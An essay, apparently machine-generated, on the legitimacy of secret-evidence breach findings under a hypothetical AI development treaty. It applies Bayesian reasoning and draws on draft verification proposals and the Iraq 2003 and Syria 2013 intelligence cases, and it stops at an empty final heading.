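# Whether findings of an AI breach can be legitimate when the evidence stays secret

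## What a secret-evidence finding asks people to believe

A breach finding is a public declaration by a state, court or other body that a party broke a rule that bound it. Some breach findings rest on evidence that the accused, the public or both are not allowed to see in full. Courts, weapons inspectorates and governments have all issued such findings, on subjects from terrorist financing to chemical weapons. Any agreement that restricts the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would also face the problem of secret evidence, because much of the proof that someone built a forbidden system would itself be dangerous or valuable.

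In a hypothetical case, a treaty forbids its members to train AI models above a certain size and has a panel of experts watch for violations. The panel announces that one member has secretly trained such a model. It has two pieces of evidence. One is a transcript in which the model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent, in more detail than any permitted model can. The other is a copy of the model's weights (the billions of numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), which the panel has traced to a company in the accused state. The panel publishes a two-page statement but withholds both pieces of evidence, and the accused government denies everything.

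### Reasons for withholding, and the people left outside

The panel withholds the transcript because publishing it would give hazardous instructions to anyone who wanted them. It withholds the weights because they are a trade secret, probably the company's most valuable one, since anyone with a copy can run the model. It may also need to protect whoever supplied the weights. If an engineer at the company smuggled them out, even a detail that only a few employees could have known might expose that person. Intelligence agencies call this protecting sources and methods, the people and techniques by which they gather information, and governments give this reason for secrecy more often than any other.

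These reasons for secrecy exclude different people from the evidence. If the transcript is hazardous, the panel can't publish it but could still show it to a few vetted scientists, including some from the accused state, which already has the model. If the evidence contains a trade secret of the accused state's own company, the panel can safely show it to that state but not to its competitors. Evidence that would reveal sources and methods must be kept from the accused state above all, because that state must not learn who talked.

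A finding has three audiences. The accused state usually knows whether the charge is true, unless a company or ministry acted without the government's knowledge, so the question for its leaders is whether they must answer it. Third states, which are neither accuser nor accused, have to decide whether to join sanctions or stop selling chips, and few have intelligence services that could check the claim. Publics have the least access to the evidence, though they bear some of the consequences of what their governments do next.

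A finding has accepted legitimacy when these people and governments in fact treat it as one they should respect. Its deserved legitimacy depends on whether it merits that respect, given how the body reached it. A finding can have either kind without the other. A careless panel with a good name may win acceptance it has not earned, and people may disbelieve a careful panel because the accused has powerful friends.

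Deserved legitimacy requires, among other things, equality of arms, the principle that each side must have a reasonable chance to present its case and answer the other's evidence. The accused state in the example might have a good answer, such as that the weights came from a smaller, permitted model that a thief altered, or that the transcript came from a model trained elsewhere. Its lawyers can't offer either explanation if they don't know what the exhibits are, and a panel that never hears such explanations will miss some of its own mistakes. But a guilty state could use disclosure to find the engineer and to hide its next project better.

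### Belief without the file

How far should someone who cannot see the evidence move on hearing the announcement? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new information, gives an answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(finding | breach) / P(finding | no breach)

The odds are the probability of a breach divided by the probability of no breach. P(finding | breach) is the hit rate, or how often the body declares a breach when there was one. P(finding | no breach) is the false-alarm rate, or how often it declares one when there was none.

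Two honest people can hear the same announcement and reach very different conclusions if they disagree about how likely the state was to cheat and how reliable the panel is. Suppose one reader thought, before the announcement, that there was a 20% chance that the state was cheating, which gives prior odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the panel has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, she should multiply those odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18. Her new odds are 4.5, which is a probability of 82%. If the false-alarm rate is 30%, she should multiply by only 3, which brings her to 43%, so she should still think the state more likely innocent than guilty. A second reader starts at 2% because he regards the accused as trustworthy. He reaches only 27% with the better panel, and about 6% if he thinks the panel's false-alarm rate is 30%.

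The formula does not take into account what is in the file. An expert who could read it would use a different ratio, comparing how likely those exhibits would be if the state had cheated and if it had not. If they were a thousand times more likely given cheating, an expert who started at 2% would reach 95%, while an outsider who started at the same point would still reach only 27%. The panel would have made the same announcement on much weaker evidence, and the outsider cannot tell which kind it had. He can account for the strength of the hidden evidence only through his trust in the panel. If the panel adds that it has "high confidence", he has to discount that statement at the same rate.

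False alarms matter far more here than misses. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% while the false-alarm rate stays at 30% increases the first reader's confidence that a breach occurred from 43% to about 45%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 30% to 5% while the hit rate stays at 90% increases it to 82%.

The false-alarm rate is also the number that outsiders know least about. A body's track record affects whether people believe it, and American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 are the standard example of a record that made later findings less credible. But the share of past findings that proved right also depends on how many of the accused were guilty, so it does not give the false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate requires counting the innocent states that the body examined and how many of them it cleared. Even if it cleared them all, it would take about 59 such cases to show with 95%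 confidence that the rate is below 5%. A new AI panel would have none. A reader who thinks rates of 5% and 30% are equally likely should use the average, 17.5%, and a finding then raises the 20% prior to 56%.

A second finding helps only if it is independent. If another body with the same error rates reached the same conclusion from its own evidence, the sceptic who began at 2% would raise his estimate from 27% to about 87%. If that body had merely interviewed the same engineer, his estimate should hardly change.

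The formula also separates the two kinds of legitimacy. People accept a body's findings according to how often they think it errs, but whether it deserves that acceptance depends on its actual error rates. Accuracy is probably not all that matters to deserving acceptance, since a state that faces sanctions has some claim to a hearing even before a panel that is nearly always right.

### What existed in late 2026

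No treaty body was responsible for judging whether a state had broken a rule about AI. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, had only agreed to talk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the two official texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary, with the White House writing "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

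US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel should let the US and China promptly warn each other of serious incidents involving their own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which reported his remarks, noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The word "incident" had no public definition either. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether it would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The same article quoted the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents from one country got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. This would reverse the secret-evidence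 problem, because the government under suspicion would hold the records that could clear it and might not want to show them.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Anyone who later alleged a breach would first have to establish what the rule was. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Americans have accused Chinese firms of copying American models, but unilaterally and outside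 any shared procedure.

### What the draft agreements provide

For rules about who would judge a breach, we have to look to researchers' proposals, and much of this work is about detection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to find illicit training runs or data centres, from satellite images to chips that report their own use. It leaves to future work how an international institution should make decisions and handle violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as tools that give one party greater confidence that another is keeping the rules. Neither paper's definition of the task includes a third state that has seen none of the evidence.

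In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty that would ban any training run using more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, but they concede that the political will for such a treaty is missing. Under one clause, unauthorised AI development beyond the limits would be presumed to aim at superintelligence. An accuser would therefore need less secret evidence, because nobody would have to prove intent.

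An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide whether a violation had occurred. A state with a concern would notify the suspected state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. The Council could then take up the dispute and, if it found a violation, call for sanctions or require the offender to give up AI hardware. Its proactive decisions need consensus, and the article setting this rule makes no exception for an accused member. Read literally, the Council could never find the United States or China in breach without that country's own vote. It would almost never report a violation by either of these two most important suspects, even a real one, so outsiders could learn nothing from its silence about them. A finding against any other country might be rather persuasive, since two rivals would have had to agree on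 it, unless outsiders suspected both of wanting to keep smaller countries out of the field.

The draft has strict confidentiality rules. Inspectors at a training site may study code and data but may not take any data away. A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site with 24 hours' notice. The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the team, which may give the Council only information relevant to the agreement. The United States and China would receive everything that the treaty's technical body collects, and the Council could show sensitive material to other governments of its choice in closed sessions. The accused may reply but has no clear right to see the evidence, which is weak protection by the standard of equality of arms. The Council must provide "appropriate information", but the draft does not specify how much, or to whom.

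Evidence may also be inconclusive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes escalating responses to ambiguous findings. The verifying side would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or staff. It could then ask for more intrusive access than the rules normally allow, and in an emergency it could demand that the suspect switch off its computing clusters during the inquiry. The paper also suggests partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter a state from combining many doubtful violations into a serious one. Such penalties would let governments act on a 43% belief that a state is in breach without pretending that it was 82%, but more than half of the states penalised at 43% would be innocent.

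The same working paper contains the most promising way around the secrecy: a compliance test that could run on the suspect's models and data and output only yes or no, so that almost nothing leaks. Scher and Thiergart describe secure processors that could support this by running only code both sides have approved and showing neither side the other's secrets. Both governments could examine such a test before any accusation and measure how often it goes wrong. Outsiders would then have a false-alarm rate to use in the formula that did not depend on a panel's reputation. The technology is not ready. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around most of the technical mechanisms until research advances.

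Whistleblowers, interviews and espionage need much less preparation, so an agreement signed soon would rely on them. But the evidence they yield is the hardest kind to show to anyone. Baker and colleagues say one drawback of national intelligence is that it is "harder for third parties to verify".

A state might not wait for a finding. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let any member with "credible evidence" of a dangerous project sabotage or bomb its facilities as a last resort, and the Council would review the action. The attacker would have to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, but the statement would not have to include the evidence.

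## The case against Iraq in 2003

Before it invaded Iraq in March 2003, the United States showed other governments part of its evidence. On 5 February, Secretary of State Colin Powell spent about 90 minutes before the UN Security Council playing intercepted calls, showing satellite photographs and relaying what informants had said. He told the members that he could not share everything, but that solid sources supported every statement. The UN Security Council's verbatim record, *The situation between Iraq and Kuwait* (2003), contains his speech and the replies, so anyone can compare what he showed with what he asked the Council to take on trust.

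After the invasion, an American-led team of weapons specialists called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. In 2004 it concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its hidden chemical stockpile in 1991.

Powell had accused Iraq both of failing to cooperate and of still having the weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Council had ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Resolution 1441, which the Council passed unanimously in November 2002, gave Iraq a last chance to comply. False statements or omissions in Iraq's weapons declaration, together with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a further "material breach". Iraq could therefore be in breach without having any weapons. For example, it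 had once declared 8,500 litres of anthrax and had never given convincing evidence that it had destroyed them. Most of the Council already agreed that Iraq had explained too little, and they had the documents that showed this. Powell needed secret intelligence to support his other accusation, that Iraq still had the weapons, and that accusation was wrong.

### Calls, trucks and tubes

Powell played three recordings in Arabic while an English translation appeared on a screen. In a call from 30 January, an officer at the headquarters of the Republican Guard, an elite force, told an officer in the field that there might be forbidden ammunition among his stocks. In the translation, he refers to an order "to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas" and tells the other man to destroy the message afterwards. When Powell repeated the call, he said the order was to "clear out all of the areas"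 and make sure that nothing was there. The translation, which his delegation supplied, contains neither the instruction to clear out the areas nor the one to make sure nothing was there.

The change matters because ten days before the call, after inspectors found 12 empty chemical warheads, Iraq had promised to search for more munitions, as Powell had just told the Council. An order to inspect scrap heaps fits that promise, while an order to clear them out suggests concealment. The instruction to destroy the message does look suspicious, but an officer afraid of being caught with forgotten shells might also have given it. In another call, a commander has "nerve agents" removed from wireless instructions. Powell took this as confirmation that Iraq had them, but it is about equally consistent with an army anxious not to sound guilty.

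The Council could not check who was speaking in the recordings Powell played, or what they had said before and after. Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, replied that modern technology could fabricate such recordings. But people without access to secret evidence could still see that Powell's paraphrase differed from the words on the screen.

The satellite photographs were harder to judge. One showed bunkers at a munitions depot at Taji, which Powell said held chemical weapons. He pointed to a small security building and a truck that he identified as a decontamination vehicle. Another picture, from 22 December, showed the truck gone and UN inspectors arriving, which he said raised the suspicion that someone had tipped Iraq off. Powell admitted that the average person, himself included, found such images hard to interpret, so the Council could see the photograph but had to trust the analysts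 who had identified the truck.

Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led the UN's inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, answered Powell nine days later. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) pointed out that the two images were taken several weeks apart. Powell had given the date of only one of them aloud. Iraq had declared the site and would have expected inspectors to visit, and Blix said the movement of munitions there could just as easily have been routine. His teams had by then made more than 400 inspections without notice, and had seen no convincing evidence in any of them that the Iraqis knew they were coming.

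Powell also described Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. He said most American experts thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while other experts and the Iraqis themselves said they were for artillery rockets. He found it odd that the tubes had to be made more precisely than comparable American rockets, and that the specifications kept getting stricter from one batch to the next. He asked why Iraq would take such trouble over something that would soon blow up.

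He did not say who the other experts were. They included the intelligence bureau of his own State Department and the Energy Department, which had much of the government's expertise on centrifuges. Both had dissented in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the American intelligence agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was probably reviving its nuclear programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. The State Department's bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons, and it called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious.

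Members of Congress could read these dissents in the classified estimate, but the public saw very little of them. An unclassified version, which the CIA issued the same month, noted that some specialists believed the tubes were probably for conventional weapons. It did not say which agencies they worked for, so readers reassured by the majority view couldn't tell that the dissenters included the people who knew most about centrifuges. It also left out the State Department's broader objection, which the White House released only in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

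The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found an answer to Powell's question about the specifications, which its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported to the Council on 7 March. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets that they wanted to copy. The copies worked badly, the project made little progress, and successive committees changed the specifications. Iraq handed over designs, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and the inspectors interviewed the staff. The inspectors concluded that the tubes were unlikely to have been meant for centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign that centrifuges would have required.

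Iraq, the accused state, held the evidence that best explained the tubes. Even an American analyst with access to every secret file in Washington would not have seen the minutes of those committees. Powell was right, though, that Iraq was not allowed to buy the tubes for any purpose, and the IAEA agreed that many of Iraq's purchases had violated sanctions.

He was also right about the Al Samoud 2 missile. He told the Council that it could fly further than 150 kilometres, and the following week experts from several countries unanimously agreed, using data that Iraq had provided.

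### Curveball

Powell's most alarming claim was that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons, mounted on trucks and railway cars. His main witness was an Iraqi chemical engineer who, he said, had supervised one of them and had been present when an accident killed 12 technicians in 1998. Three more sources supported the account: a civil engineer, an unnamed person "in a position to know" and an Iraqi major who had defected. Powell showed the Council detailed drawings of the factories, which Americans had made from the informants' descriptions, but no photograph of a real one. He said he was withholding the engineer's name because Saddam Hussein would kill the man if he found him.

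Powell did not tell the Council that the CIA had never spoken to this engineer, whose code name was Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) traces his story through declassified documents, official inquiries and memoirs. The man, whom CBS News identified as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, asked for asylum in Munich in November 1999 and told Germany's foreign intelligence service about the factories. The Germans shared their reports with the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which passed them to the CIA. Alwan spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans recorded his statements in German, and the Americans translated those records into English. The only American official who met him before the invasion worried that he might be an alcoholic and was not sure that he was who he claimed to be.

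In the autumn of 2002, Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, asked a German intelligence officer in Washington about the source. By Drumheller's account, the officer expressed serious doubts. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later wrote that the officer remembered saying only that nobody could verify the source's information. CIA officers met in December to settle whether the source was reliable, but failed to agree. Drumheller's side distrusted him, while the agency's weapons analysts, who had already relied on him for the October estimate, defended him. On 20 December, the CIA's Berlin station forwarded a letter in which the head of the German service repeated that the Americans could not have direct access to the source. Tenet says he never saw the letter.

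At the end of January, Powell began a review of every item in the draft speech. His staff and the CIA's specialists spent several days on it at the agency's headquarters. During the review, an aide to the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, asked Berlin for further assurances about Curveball, and Berlin answered cautiously. Drumheller says he warned Tenet by telephone the night before the speech, but Tenet remembers only asking Drumheller for a phone number. Tenet and McLaughlin deny knowing that Curveball might be a fabricator. Prados finds their denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Whoever is right, some people at the CIA had doubts, and the Council did not hear of them.

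Powell had a security clearance, expert help and a strong personal interest in getting the facts right. These were not enough, because the CIA itself did not have the interview transcripts, which the Germans had refused to hand over. Powell could ask the analysts how confident they were, but their confidence came from translated reports about a man they had not been able to question.

The other witnesses made the story look much stronger than it was. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that the major was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his reports, and the speech still included his claims. Suppose a listener had thought there was a 20% chance that the factories existed, and that each witness was three times as likely to tell this story if they existed than if they didn't. Four independent witnesses would have raised his estimate to about 95%. If the other three were only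 repeating the first, it should have risen only to 43%.

Governments could mislead one another in the same way. Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, who chaired the meeting, told the Council that Powell's findings came from a close exchange of information and partly matched information Germany had. Fischer did not say which findings he meant, but if they included the mobile factories, Germany was confirming an American claim that had come from Germany.

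Mistakes about one type of weapon also led to mistakes about others. An analyst explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* that much of the agencies' confidence about chemical weapons rested on their confidence about biological ones. In May 2003, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency announced that they had found mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected within days, and was right again. The CIA did not formally disown Curveball's reports until June 2004. In 2011, he told The Guardian that he had made the story up.

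### The Niger documents

Powell did not repeat an accusation President Bush had made a week earlier. Citing the British government, Bush had said that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. A foreign government had given American officials documents that appeared to record an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. According to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), which the agency released with redactions in 2019, the United States gave the documents to the IAEA in February 2003 and expressed concern about whether they were genuine.

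The inspectors compared the form, contents and signatures of the documents with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. They also questioned the governments of Niger and Iraq, which both denied any sale. Iraq said one of its officials had visited several African countries in 1999, and it thought this trip might have led to the reports. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic and that outside experts agreed. Four days later, the CIA wrote that it did not dispute his conclusion.

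The check had taken about a month and needed no secret technique. If Washington had only said it had documents proving a sale, the IAEA could not have checked them, and the claim might have gone unrefuted for years. Britain stood by part of the claim, saying it had other intelligence about Iraqi interest in African uranium, and a British inquiry led by Lord Butler accepted in 2004 that this part was well founded. Because Britain did not publish that intelligence, outsiders had to decide whether to trust Butler.

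### How governments and publics responded

Of the fourteen other states on the Council, Britain, Spain and Bulgaria said after Powell's speech that Iraq was in breach, and treated his evidence as confirmation. The other eleven wanted inspections to continue. Russia said that its experts would have to study the information and that only the inspectors could say how far Iraq was complying. China and Syria asked for the evidence to go to the inspectors, and France proposed doubling or tripling their number.

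The two official summaries of the meeting stressed different things. The United Nations' *Briefing Security council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003) noted in its headline that several members had called for more time. The American government's *Security Council United on Need to Disarm Iraq* (Aita, 2003) led with the members' agreement that Iraq must disarm. Both were accurate, because most members shared Powell's suspicions but did not accept his conclusion that time had run out. France's foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, said that evidence pointed to a possible stock of anthrax, but he asked whether the threat was grave enough to justify force. A government's refusal to support the war therefore did not prove that it disbelieved the intelligence.

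Iraq had little chance to defend itself. Fischer had asked everyone except Powell to keep to seven minutes. In a letter two weeks later, Aldouri (2003) complained that this was too short to refute a 90-minute presentation. He had used some of his time to say that inspectors had already visited the sites named by President Bush, the British prime minister Tony Blair and the CIA, and had found none of the allegations true. This argument was useful because it concerned how earlier accusations had fared when checked. But Iraq had lied about its weapons for years, and few governments would take its word. The same argument was much more credible coming from the inspectors. Blix told the Council that intelligence had led his teams to nuclear documents in a private house, but in other cases to sites that held nothing forbidden. After visiting more than 300 sites, they had found only a small number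 of empty chemical munitions.

Powell's speech increased support for the war in the United States. Prados writes that people generally regard it as one of the Bush administration's most effective steps in winning over the media and the public. It was much less persuasive abroad. On 15 February, ten days after the speech, millions of people marched against the war, with some of the largest crowds in London, Rome and Madrid, whose governments supported Washington. Many of the marchers would presumably have opposed an invasion even if Iraq had had large stocks of anthrax, so the crowds are a poor measure of how many people thought Powell was wrong.

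The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a new resolution to clear the way for war. They gave up on 17 March because they could not get enough support, and the invasion began three days later.

### Why the agencies were wrong

President Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to examine the failure. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor collection, serious analytical errors and the agencies' failure to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. It found no indication that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and said their analysts had believed what they told the president.

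The Senate Intelligence Committee had reached a similar verdict in 2004. It found that most of the October estimate's major judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence reports. The committee also described a shared presumption that Iraq had the weapons, which led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as proof. In Britain, Butler's inquiry found that the government had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was warranted, and that its public dossier of September 2002 had made the evidence seem fuller and firmer than it was. John Chilcot's inquiry into Britain's part in the war concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

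The American inquiry said less about the politicians. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington think tank, objected that the commission's mandate covered only the intelligence agencies' performance. The commission wanted policymakers to push the agencies harder, but Carnegie argued that nobody could judge this advice without knowing whether the White House had already pushed them too hard. Even if every analyst was sincere, the White House could have picked out the most frightening parts of what they wrote.

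According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe that he might still have weapons of mass destruction, so he had a reason to leave doubts in place even though they endangered him. The analysts reasonably but wrongly took his evasiveness as a sign of guilt.

### Would disclosure have helped?

The inquiries suggest that secrecy explains only part of the failure. The people with the greatest access to the intelligence also believed in the weapons. The WMD Commission found that even the president's daily intelligence briefings had overstated the case through attention-grabbing headlines and the repetition of questionable data. Powell disclosed the dispute over the tubes in general terms and played the intercepted calls aloud, but neither step corrected the error. Publishing more of the same material would probably have produced more argument among people who could not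 interpret satellite photographs or judge a centrifuge.

Still, the claims that outsiders could examine did not hold up. Blix undermined the story about the trucks in nine days, and the IAEA exposed the Niger documents as forgeries in about a month. Unlike most readers of a published file, these inspectors could check the evidence by visiting the depot, reading Iraq's committee minutes and obtaining real letters from Niger. They also did not have to defend the October estimate. Curveball's story, which secrecy protected best, lasted longest. A few hours of hostile questioning by someone who knew Iraq's weapons plants might have discredited it, without Germany having to reveal his name to the public or to Saddam Hussein.

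So bad analysis produced the error, and secrecy kept several parts of it from people who could have caught them. The remedy for Curveball was to give a few qualified sceptics access. Officials could also, without exposing any source, have told the public which departments dissented about the tubes.

Even so, the inspectors could not have cleared Iraq by March 2003. Blix said that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, and that nobody should assume it existed or rule it out. Refuting one accusation after another should have made a fair observer less confident that Iraq had the weapons, but it could not have proved that Iraq had none. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that three months of intrusive inspections had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. No rule obliged the United States to wait for the inspectors to finish, and it invaded 13 days later.

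## Syria in 2013 and Ukraine in 2022: how long the damage lasted

Ten years after the invasion of Iraq, Britain and the United States again accused an Arab government over chemical weapons, and again kept part of their evidence secret. Early on 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying nerve agent hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus. Within ten days, Britain and the United States had both published findings that President Bashar al-Assad's forces were responsible, and the British House of Commons had refused to back military action.

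Few people doubted that someone had used chemical weapons. The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières reported that three hospitals had received about 3,600 patients with symptoms consistent with a chemical attack in three hours, and many videos of the victims were online. But none of this showed who had fired the rockets. The two governments relied partly on secret intelligence to identify who was responsible.

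Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the prime minister, gave its finding in *Syria* (2013), a short letter with a one-page assessment attached. The committee called the regime's responsibility "highly likely". It argued that the regime had used chemical weapons at least 14 times before, that no rebel group could have mounted an attack of this size, and that "some intelligence" pointed to the regime. The chairman, Jon Day, described this intelligence as limited but growing. He wrote that some of it was highly sensitive, but that the prime minister, David Cameron, had seen it all. The committee admitted that it could see no obvious reason for Assad to escalate while UN inspectors were in the country.

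Much of this argument depended on the 14 earlier attacks, but the letter gave no dates or places for them. The committee based its confidence in them on its review of intelligence reports and diplomatic and open sources. A reader who distrusted British intelligence about Ghouta therefore had little reason to trust it about the earlier attacks. The Irish Times' *British report on attack is informed speculation* also criticised the lack of scientific evidence.

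The U.S. Government's published assessment was more detailed. It expressed "high confidence", which it defined as the strongest position its agencies could take short of confirmation. Satellites had detected rocket launches from Syrian government territory about 90 minutes before the first reports of a chemical attack on social media. Chemical weapons personnel had been working near a mixing site from 18 August until the morning of the attack. The Americans had also intercepted communications in which a senior official confirmed the use of chemical weapons and worried that the UN inspectors would find evidence. They published only a paraphrase of these communications, with no recording or transcript. In 2003, listeners had been able to compare Powell's paraphrase of an intercepted call with the translation on the screen.

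The Americans counted 1,429 dead, while the British said at least 350. The figures are compatible, since the British one was a minimum, but the American document did not explain how the Americans got such an exact number.

### The Commons vote

Cameron recalled Parliament and opened the debate on 29 August. According to the House of Commons record, *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), he told MPs that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. He claimed much less for his secret evidence than Powell had. He said that the case did not depend on particular pieces of intelligence, and that MPs would have to make a judgement because there was no "100% certainty" about who was responsible.

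Many MPs were unwilling to make it on his terms. The Remote Warfare Programme's *Pacifism or Pragmatism?* (2018) counted 100 mentions of the Iraq war in the debate. *Interpreting the Syria vote* (Strong, 2015), a close reading of the speeches, found MPs especially suspicious of secret intelligence, perhaps because they could not verify it. The Labour MP Roger Godsiff said he would never again believe an assurance from any prime minister. Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary during the invasion of Iraq, said the intelligence failure had raised the bar for military action. Several MPs questioned the regime's motive. George Galloway said everybody knew the regime was bad enough to carry out the attack, but he questioned whether it was mad enough.

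Kaarbo and Kenealy (2016), in *Precedents, Parliaments, and Foreign Policy*, found that most of the references to Iraq concerned how Tony Blair's government had reached its decision. MPs wanted the UN inspectors to finish, and they wanted to see more of the intelligence. Lewis, a Conservative MP, asked Cameron whether Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee could see the material (Lewis, 2013, in *Foreign Affairs*). The committee's members had top-secret clearance and included both supporters and opponents of intervention. Curveball's story had lacked this kind of scrutiny. But the House voted the same night, which left little time for a review.

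MPs rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272, according to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013). They also rejected a Labour alternative by 332 to 220. Cameron ruled out British participation, and President Obama postponed the American strikes.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to distrust of the intelligence. Most MPs supported one of two motions, both of which left military action possible, subject to a second vote. Kaarbo and Kenealy found that the 30 Conservative rebels mainly doubted that missile strikes would do any good, but also blame poor party management, since the whips began courting doubtful MPs too late. Strong notes that only 61 MPs spoke and that most of those who voted followed their parties. Still, the government's motion would have passed if seven of its opponents had voted for it, so either distrust or bad whipping could have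 decided the result by swaying very few MPs.

A later debate gives some idea of what MPs objected to. In September 2014 the Commons approved air strikes in Iraq against the jihadist group ISIS. Ministers did not need secret evidence, because anyone could watch the group's videos of its murders. Few MPs doubted that action was necessary, although many still worried that it would fail. But the evidence was not the only difference from 2013, because the Iraqi government had also asked for help.

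### Belief without trust

The public was often more willing to believe the charge than to trust the governments making it. A mid-2013 YouGov poll, taken before Ghouta but after earlier reports of sarin, found that 40% of Britons trusted their own government to investigate chemical weapons in Syria and 46% did not. Only 29% trusted the United States, while 52% trusted the UN. Yet 60% thought Assad's troops had probably used such weapons, about twice as many as thought the rebels had. These answers can be consistent, because someone who already thinks a government has the weapons and is ruthless enough to use them can believe that it did without much help from an intelligence agency.

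American opinion after the attack followed a similar pattern. In a Pew Research Center (2013) survey of 1,000 adults between 29 August and 1 September, 53% saw clear evidence that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons against civilians, while 23% did not. Only 29% favoured air strikes and 48% opposed them. In Britain, polling reported in Channel 4's *Syria* (2013) found that 22% supported British missile strikes, 51% opposed them, and 63% thought strikes would make matters worse. A government that assumed opponents of the strikes doubted its evidence would have greatly overestimated the number of doubters.

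These polls can't show how far Iraq had lowered trust, because they did not repeat questions asked before 2003. They do suggest that Britons would rather have heard from the UN. In a ComRes survey reported by The Independent, 80% wanted the UN to approve any strikes first.

The UN inspectors' mandate was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, and it barred them from deciding who. On 16 September they reported clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin, a nerve agent, to Ghouta. This confirmed the part of the accusation that few people disputed. In the same month Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons, and it then declared about 1,300 tonnes of them, which showed that its stockpile was real, unlike Iraq's in 2003. A separate UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2014 that the attackers had probably had access to the Syrian army's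 stockpile, but it did not name them.

In April 2018, after another chemical attack, Prime Minister Theresa May ordered much the same operation that Cameron had proposed. She did not ask the Commons beforehand, and she won the vote that followed. Strong compared the two debates in *UK intervention in Syria* and found that the share of speeches mentioning Iraq had nearly halved. MPs who mentioned Iraq were more likely than average to vote against the government in 2013, but less likely than average in 2018. Changes of vote among MPs who sat in both parliaments raised the government's majority by 84.

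This is weak evidence that MPs trusted intelligence again. May's strikes were already over, so MPs did not have to authorise military action based on secret evidence. Strong thinks she would probably have won a vote beforehand too, because many MPs had come to see the 2013 refusal as a mistake. They had changed their minds about the consequences of doing nothing, which did not require them to think better of the intelligence committee.

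### Does secrecy make a claim more persuasive?

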